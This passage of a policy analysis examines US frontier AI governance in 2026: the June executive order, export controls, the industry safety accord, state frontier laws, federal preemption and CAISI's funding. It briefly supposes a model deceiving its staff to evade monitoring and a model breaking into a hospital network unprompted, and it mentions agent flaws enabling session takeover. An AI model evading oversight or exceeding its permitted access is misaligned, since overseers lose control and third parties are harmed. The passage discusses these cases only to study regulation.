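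The administration's allies stress delay more than any other drawback. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed a cut in the order's review period from 90 days to 30. He wrote that laboratories could now complete the review alongside their other preparations without postponing a release, and that "in the AI race, every day counts", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). For a model that would earn $20 billion in its first year, a 90-day wait puts off about $4.9 billion in sales, and a 30-day wait about $1.6 billion. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that American limits on release could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

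Delaying a model can also make people less safe. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A hospital that gets such a tool a month late has one less month to fix its network before attackers have something similar. This is a strong argument against keeping a model from everyone, but a weaker one against delaying its public release, because a developer can give the model to hospitals and banks first.

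Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is a fifth of annual revenue for a $100 million company and a thousandth for a $20 billion one. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by requiring audits only of large developers. Requiring a license for every model above a computing threshold would be harder on newcomers.

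The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also objects that if a company cannot earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can demand concessions in exchange for approval. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech.

### Criminal, liability and export law

Supporters of this position also argue that the government already has laws against the harms it fears. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and cites the federal statutes on computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity fraud. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. The task force's duties include advising on laws that would promote innovation "without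 burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

These statutes work best against a person who misuses a model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law on computer intrusion, generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. If a model breaks into a hospital's network without anyone asking it to, prosecutors may not find a person with the required intent.

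The hospital could still sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to find the right precautions themselves, so no official has to predict them in advance. But this incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay only a tenth of it, so most of the loss falls on the victims.

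The government can use export law to stop a model before it hurts anyone, as it did with Mythos and Fable. But Congress wrote that law to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, and exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. A developer therefore has fewer ways to challenge an export restriction than it would a final order under the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who worries that licensing would give the White House leverage has reason to worry about export law too.

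### The June 2026 executive order

Trump had planned to sign the order in late May. He canceled the ceremony at the last minute because he "didn't like certain aspects" and worried about competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. He signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, highlights two changes. The new text shortened the review period, which some in the industry had wanted to reduce to 14 days, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

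The order put the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge of designing the system. Commerce, whose staff already test models, has only a consulting role. According to Mondaq (2026), some commentators questioned the choice of the Treasury because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its core skills.

The agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

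Latham & Watkins notes that the 30 days come before the release to partners, although some news reports said they come before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government could start testing on August 2. If it found a serious problem, the developer would still have the month between the two releases to fix it before the public got the model. But the order gives officials no power to require the fix.

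The benchmarking process measures only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test the model under its separate agreements with developers, if the developer consented.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but the order also says it leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. The Commerce Department could use export law to block a release without contradicting the order's text.

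### What the government did next

The department did so ten days later. The events that followed led critics to doubt that the system was voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Mythos and Fable |
| June 26 | At the government's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
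| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August 1 | Deadline for the voluntary framework, which a White House official says the agencies met |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation, which usually favors lighter regulation, reached the same conclusion in June.

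The evidence for this is good but incomplete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan because the government asked. The Center infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, which is likely but hard to prove. OpenAI said that a limited release was the best way to work with the administration toward wider access. Both episodes came before the agencies finished the framework, so they show how the administration used its influence that summer rather than how the finished system works.

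Outsiders can learn little about the finished system. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing in early August, and that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. Conner noted that the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public measure of computing or ability to tell whether to expect a review.

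### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's second instrument is a one-page agreement that Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

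Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
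- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. The four commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government. Two companies could therefore both comply with the accord even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one, and the public might not know that the audits differed.

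The accord has no legal force and created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies could still get into trouble for false statements about it, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers and has done so over broken promises about privacy and data security. A signatory would run that risk if it advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

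The companies had no public timetable until December 3, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards should be in force, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them.

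### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes him as saying that it coordinates the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also told it to protect Americans' interests and manage the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

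Its chair, Jay Clayton, heads the intelligence agencies and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during Trump's first term. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Carter (2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

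The force has 120 days to report to the president, so the deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. Its reported charter covers AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

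So far the force has mostly held meetings and made requests. In mid-October it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force cannot itself fine a laboratory that does not report an incident. Its members also took part in the December meeting on the accord. Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing.

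Clayton expects oversight of AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve have companies manage risk. The comparison does not fit a voluntary system well, because banks and brokers discuss their risks with officials who can fine them for breaking the rules. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton ran it and won more than $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

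### When a developer refuses

The most obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can withdraw, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to. Defenders reply that refusal has consequences. Mondaq observes that a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage, so participation may become nearly mandatory in practice. Companies also benefit from taking part, since government testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed.

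Testing is still voluntary if companies cooperate to protect their reputations or get free expertise, but not if they do so under threat of national security scrutiny. If companies cooperate because they fear an export order, the government has a licensing power after all, without published requirements or a normal appeal. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a related concern that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

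Supporters of voluntary testing could escape this difficulty by accepting a narrow emergency law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would define a power that is now improvised, without requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. Testing could remain voluntary, but developers could still refuse it, so officials might miss a danger that would justify an emergency order.

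### When rivals do not wait

Competition pressures even developers that want to be careful to cut testing short. Suppose two companies have new models ready, and both think another month of testing would be wise. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, its rival takes the early sales. Each may therefore release immediately, even though both would prefer a rule that made them both wait.

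The accord deals with part of this problem because the main American rivals made the same promises. But they did not promise to delay any model, and none of them has a right to see another's audits. A company that suspects its competitors of cutting corners can only trust them or do the same.

Defenders answer that a federal law would not solve the problem either, because it would not bind developers in China. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. If the best Chinese model were six months behind, a one-month delay would use up a sixth of the lead, which a company could probably accept to prevent a disaster. If it were six weeks behind, the same delay would use up most of the lead. The argument is therefore stronger against long or repeated delays than against a short delay for a model that looks unusually dangerous.

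OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed binding federal rules that they would have to obey themselves. Their proposals count against the claim that such rules would cripple the leading American developers, who know their own costs better than the White House does. The proposals are weaker evidence about what smaller companies could bear, and defenders of the voluntary approach can say that they prove little, since a large company may want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. The two companies want something different from last summer's permissions. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE.

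The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A defender of voluntary testing can agree and still want to see first which controls work. The deadlines at the end of December and January offer an early test. If a signatory hired no auditor and faced no consequence, it would be hard to argue that a voluntary promise was enough.

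## Authority shared with the states

Frontier developers in the United States already have legal safety duties under state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier safety law while Congress has debated whether to pass one. Defenders of shared authority want a federal law to add to the state rules, while their opponents want it to replace them.

### What the three state laws require

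California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

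Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

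New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text drops the ban and closely follows California's law, but it is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

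Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted auditing standards. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the act does not expressly allow any official to write rules defining those phrases. A document from Trahan's office implies that attorneys general have the main role in enforcement in all three states, since it promises that they would "retain" their powers under a federal law.

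Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and on how companies report risks internally. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official halt a dangerous model.

### The case for keeping state power

The states' best argument is that they have legislated and Congress has not. Their laws have also served as a model for Congress. According to Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress had barred state AI laws in 2025, as some Republicans wanted, its drafters would have had no enacted frontier AI law to copy.

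States can also try different rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called states "laboratories of democracy" at a December 1 debate. So far, the transparency rules in the three states are nearly identical, and the useful differences are the audits in Illinois and the rulemaking office in New York. The effects of these differences will be hard to separate because the same few companies must obey all three laws. A developer that tightens its procedures for the Illinois auditor will probably use them in California too.

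The three laws are similar, which also weakens the complaint that developers face a confusing patchwork. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

State power matters most if federal officials do nothing. Suppose a developer publishes a false account of its safety tests, and the U.S. Attorney General declines to sue because the company's owner is close to the president. Today, California's attorney general could still sue under SB 53. The president's party will rarely hold all fifty state attorney general offices, so at least one state attorney general is likely to have no political reason to protect the company. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal system under several bills, has generally signaled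 skepticism about AI safety concerns.

States are less useful as a second enforcer against dangers that nobody has disclosed. A state can punish a company for breaking its own published framework, but the state would struggle to find out for itself whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

### The case for exclusive federal power

A pathogen made with a model's help would spread across state borders. Legislators in a developer's home state have a reason to be too lenient, because their state gets most of the tax revenue and jobs while the whole country shares the danger. Legislators in a state with no frontier developer have a reason to be too strict, because other states would bear the economic losses. Only Congress answers to voters in both kinds of state. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government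 and keep state authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online.

States also lack the classified information that some weapons tests require, and the federal government decides which state officials may see it. Bullock adds that the federal government has far more experience with complicated technical regulation than any state. His example is the Illinois audits, where the developer pays its auditor and, without detailed rules, auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. Bullock says that Elon Musk's xAI complies with it by publishing a brief, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

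This is a strong argument for creating a federal regulator but a much weaker one for abolishing the state laws. A thin framework in California does not harm a better federal one. Bullock himself would accept losing the state frontier laws only in exchange for strong federal versions of the same duties.

Duplication does have a cost. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned at the same debate that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions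 and concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few dealt with frontier models. A small business that uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53, so its costs are weak evidence on whether to displace that law.

The democratic objection, that one state's rules can affect people who have no vote there, is harder to answer. A developer that sells the same model nationwide is likely to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. About eight in nine Americans live outside California and cannot vote there. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. The Constitution does not forbid this kind of influence. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined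 pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress can pass its own law if it dislikes the result.

### How a ceiling and a floor work

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also specify which state laws it displaces. Lawyers call both effects preemption. The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may require employers to pay more, which a ceiling would forbid.

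Suppose a state law gives developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, while the federal limit is 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. At noon on Monday, March 1, a developer learns that one of its models has deceived its staff to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

| Federal law | Report due to the state | Report due to the Commerce Department |
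|---|---|---|
| None | Tuesday at noon | None |
| Ceiling | None | Thursday at noon |
| Floor | Tuesday at noon | Thursday at noon |

With no federal law, the same developer would also owe California a report by March 16, and many states would require nothing. Under a ceiling, the developer writes one report, but the state cannot require the earlier warning, even if its officials think two days could matter. Under a floor, the developer writes two reports about the same facts, and the federal limit would replace California's weaker 15-day limit.

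Reporting to both governments is a small burden if they want the same information, but a larger one if they define an incident differently, because lawyers must then check each event under each definition. Different definitions also make it harder to tell which law is stricter. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If California cut its deadline to 24 hours and kept its definition, its law would require faster reporting than the federal one but would cover fewer thefts. A federal floor therefore needs a rule on who compares the laws and whether to compare them as a whole or clause by clause.

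SB 53 already provides a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then satisfy the state by complying with the federal rule. If other states copied this clause, companies could send one report without Congress taking power from any state.

### What the federal bills would displace

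The June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that this would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office's document described the three frontier laws as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

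The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, external auditing, or incident reporting. States keep generally applicable laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. But section 9 has no expiry date, so Fiefia's complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies more strongly to it than to the June draft.

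The word "new" could cause a long lawsuit. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but California could argue that SB 53 is already in force and therefore imposes nothing new. The June draft would have ruled out this argument by barring states from letting such laws "continue in effect", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The July text dropped that phrase. A developer would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that the ban on enforcing state laws would otherwise have little effect.

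The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting duty covers only developers of frontier models, but its limit on the states covers incidents involving any AI model. If someone stole the weights of a specialized biology model trained with a hundredth of the bill's computing threshold, the developer would have no duty under the bill to report the theft, and a state could not pass an AI law requiring it to.

The bill also leaves states some powers, perhaps unintentionally. Section 9 does not mention orders to halt a model, and the clause that makes the Secretary's emergency order the exclusive means of restriction binds only federal officials. A state could therefore try to let its governor halt a model within the state, though a court might find that such a law conflicts with the federal system. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, and would partly make up for the bill's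 lack of one.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | A stricter state law on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of any model | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Displaced, with no end date |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Stays in force |
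| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not specified in the announcement | Stays in force |

In the summary of her revision, Trahan calls its approach "floor preemption", but without bill text it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise a floor. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says it "leaves room for Utah and other states", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

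Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the July text. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws in the same three areas. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has defended the act's "clear, uniform" standards as preferable to a fifty-state patchwork.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, suggests a route between the two. Congress would match the strongest protection that any state has adopted. Courts would settle direct contradictions between state and federal law under the ordinary rules on conflict. Companies would then have a common standard, and states would have little reason to go further until the technology changed. Getting Congress to pass the strongest version would be difficult, because the industry would lose the main thing it hopes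 to gain from a federal law.

### What state attorneys general could do under the FRONTIER Act

The July bill lets state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules even though it stops their states from writing stricter ones. An attorney general who opts in can receive incident reports and IVOs' assessments of very large developers, and can sue over violations of the reporting, framework or verification duties.

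The state must normally notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing, and the federal government can then intervene. If the U.S. Attorney General has sued the developer over a violation, no state can sue over it while that case is pending. If the state sues first and the federal government follows, the court must suspend the state's case on the violations both cases cover. It resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits.

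This prevents a company from having to fight fifty lawsuits over one mistake. It also gives an administration a way to protect a company it favors. Suppose a developer hides an incident, the U.S. Attorney General does not act, and Illinois sues for $50 million. The Attorney General could then file a second case, which would freeze the first, and settle it for $1 million. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, Illinois could not continue its case.

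States also depend on the Commerce Department for their role. State attorneys general opt in under regulations that the new Under Secretary must write, and those regulations are not among the three sets of rules that the summary from Trahan's office lists as due within 180 days. An Under Secretary who opposed state involvement could delay them, and a state might have to sue to get them issued. Unlike the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General, a state that has opted in has no right to see an IVO's full report on request, but it can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction it considers too broad.

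No state can issue an emergency order or sue a company for defying one. The bill gives the public some protection if a captured federal government ignores a violation, but it lets state attorneys general do little if the Secretary leaves a dangerous model on sale.

### The contest over preemption since 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike it, and on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. The vote shows that few senators supported displacing state laws with no federal rules to replace them. It is weaker evidence about a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would put federal duties in their place.

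Supporters tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump wrote in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders could not find enough support and left preemption out.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. The order itself could not override a state law, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a rule authorized by a statute can do that. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general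 from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed an effort by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In the main court challenge, xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge decided the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they set no precedent against frontier safety laws.

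In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory has another weakness for frontier models, because there is still no federal regulatory scheme for a state law to conflict with.

The administration has also lobbied state legislatures. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill HB 286 and considered it unfixable. The bill would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

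When the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify displacing state safeguards.

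These fears came from the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock pointed out that no existing federal preemption law uses it, so nobody could predict with confidence how courts would apply it. He thought they would probably reject the narrow reading, that the clause would preempt only the three frontier laws and later ones like them. He argued that if the sponsors meant the narrow reading, they should write it into the text, and that many opponents would then drop their objections. The July bill took a step in that direction by listing the three subjects it covers.

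The November elections strengthened the states' side. Democrats gained six governorships and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and Lau and colleagues suggest that states may now move faster than Congress. The elections are weaker evidence of which government voters want to regulate AI. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters, but that group could include both people who want one strict national law and people who want each state to decide.

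Lieu objects to a ceiling, but he said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia won his June primary against a sitting state senator and plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. If the bill passes, most of the duties it would place on developers would be displaced by the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Under Trahan's revision, a shorter federal deadline would replace the bill's 15-day one, but Utah could keep any provision stricter than the federal law.

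## Whether a federal agency can build the capacity

Whichever department holds the federal power will need staff who can tell a developer when it is wrong about its own model. Supporters of a regulator believe Congress can attract them by setting a clear task and funding it. OpenAI, too, had asked policymakers by August to give CAISI more funding and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Sceptics answer that the best researchers will stay with employers that offer better pay and more computing power, and that officials will still be learning to test one model when its successor goes on sale.

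The sceptics' argument is strongest against an agency that tries to know everything a developer knows, and weaker against one that only tests the product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, can crash-test cars without designing them. Testing an AI model is harder because there is no agreed set of tests, but it takes far fewer people and chips than training one.

### What the work requires

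A regulator also has to write rules that survive in court, check companies' records and bring cases. The Commerce Department set up CAISI to test and advise, so the center has little of what those other tasks require.

| Need | What CAISI has |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | A small technical team, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 |
| Early access to models | Agreements with five major developers, any of which can withdraw |
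| Secure computing | No known cluster of its own that could safely hold a frontier model's weights |
| Classified facilities | Working relationships with the national laboratories, which have them |
| Rule writers | No power to make binding rules, so no staff for that purpose |
| Inspectors | No right to enter a company or demand its records |
| Lawyers | The department's lawyers for advice, but no rules to enforce |

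Transformer describes the evaluators as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It named among them Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but he has since left. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a news site, that three more senior officials would move to the White House. Such departures are harder for a small agency to absorb than a large one, because a small agency may lose its only expert on a subject.

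Computing is the easiest item on the list to buy. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and cabling, the cluster would cost about $5 million to $20 million.

Some tests require a model's weights, which are hard to protect because an agency that stores the weights of several developers becomes an attractive target for foreign spies. The Federation's memo therefore proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Under the memo's timetable, construction would begin only after a year or more of preparation. In the meantime, the center could use classified computers at the national laboratories if the Energy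 Department had computing time to spare.

### The money

Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their technology. ABC News reports $10 million, apparently excluding the loan. This difference also explains why the two outlets compare CAISI differently with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and ABC News reports about eight times, but both ratios imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million.

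The proposals in Congress range widely. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers the committee debate on H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the larger sum proposed in that draft.

| Budget | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
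|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| CAISI's appropriation with the loan | About $15 million | Available this year |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | Draft |
| Federation of American Scientists' enlarged center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set it up | Proposal from 2025 |
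| UK AISI | About $80–90 million | Current, estimated from press comparisons |

The $20 million in H.R. 9363 reflects the House's ceiling on new authorizations rather than an estimate of what the work costs. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reports that he then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure.

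The draft authorizes $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, which would match the UK institute's budget and fall within the Federation's range for running costs, but would not also pay for the Federation's secure facility. Set-up would cost $155 million to $275 million, leaving $25 million to $145 million, or at most about $48 million a year, to run a center that the Federation expects to cost at least $67 million a year. Fees could cover part of the gap. The Federation supports the idea and made its estimate in mid-2025, so the true cost could be well above or below it.

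### What the American and British testers have found

The British institute, AISI, is the best evidence that a government can do this work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found. Both companies had their own safety teams and strong reasons to find the weaknesses first. AISI has no power to regulate them and, like CAISI, gets access by agreement, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff.

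Neither document credits CAISI with finding any weakness, but this comparison is limited evidence against CAISI because developers decide which findings to describe and a classified result would not appear. In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its own assessments. In September 2025 OpenAI did credit CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

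This, together with the weaknesses CAISI found in Anthropic's safeguards, suggests that its testers can find important faults when they have access and time. It is more doubtful whether they can examine every important release. With a third as many staff as AISI, CAISI has to choose between testing more models and testing each one more thoroughly.

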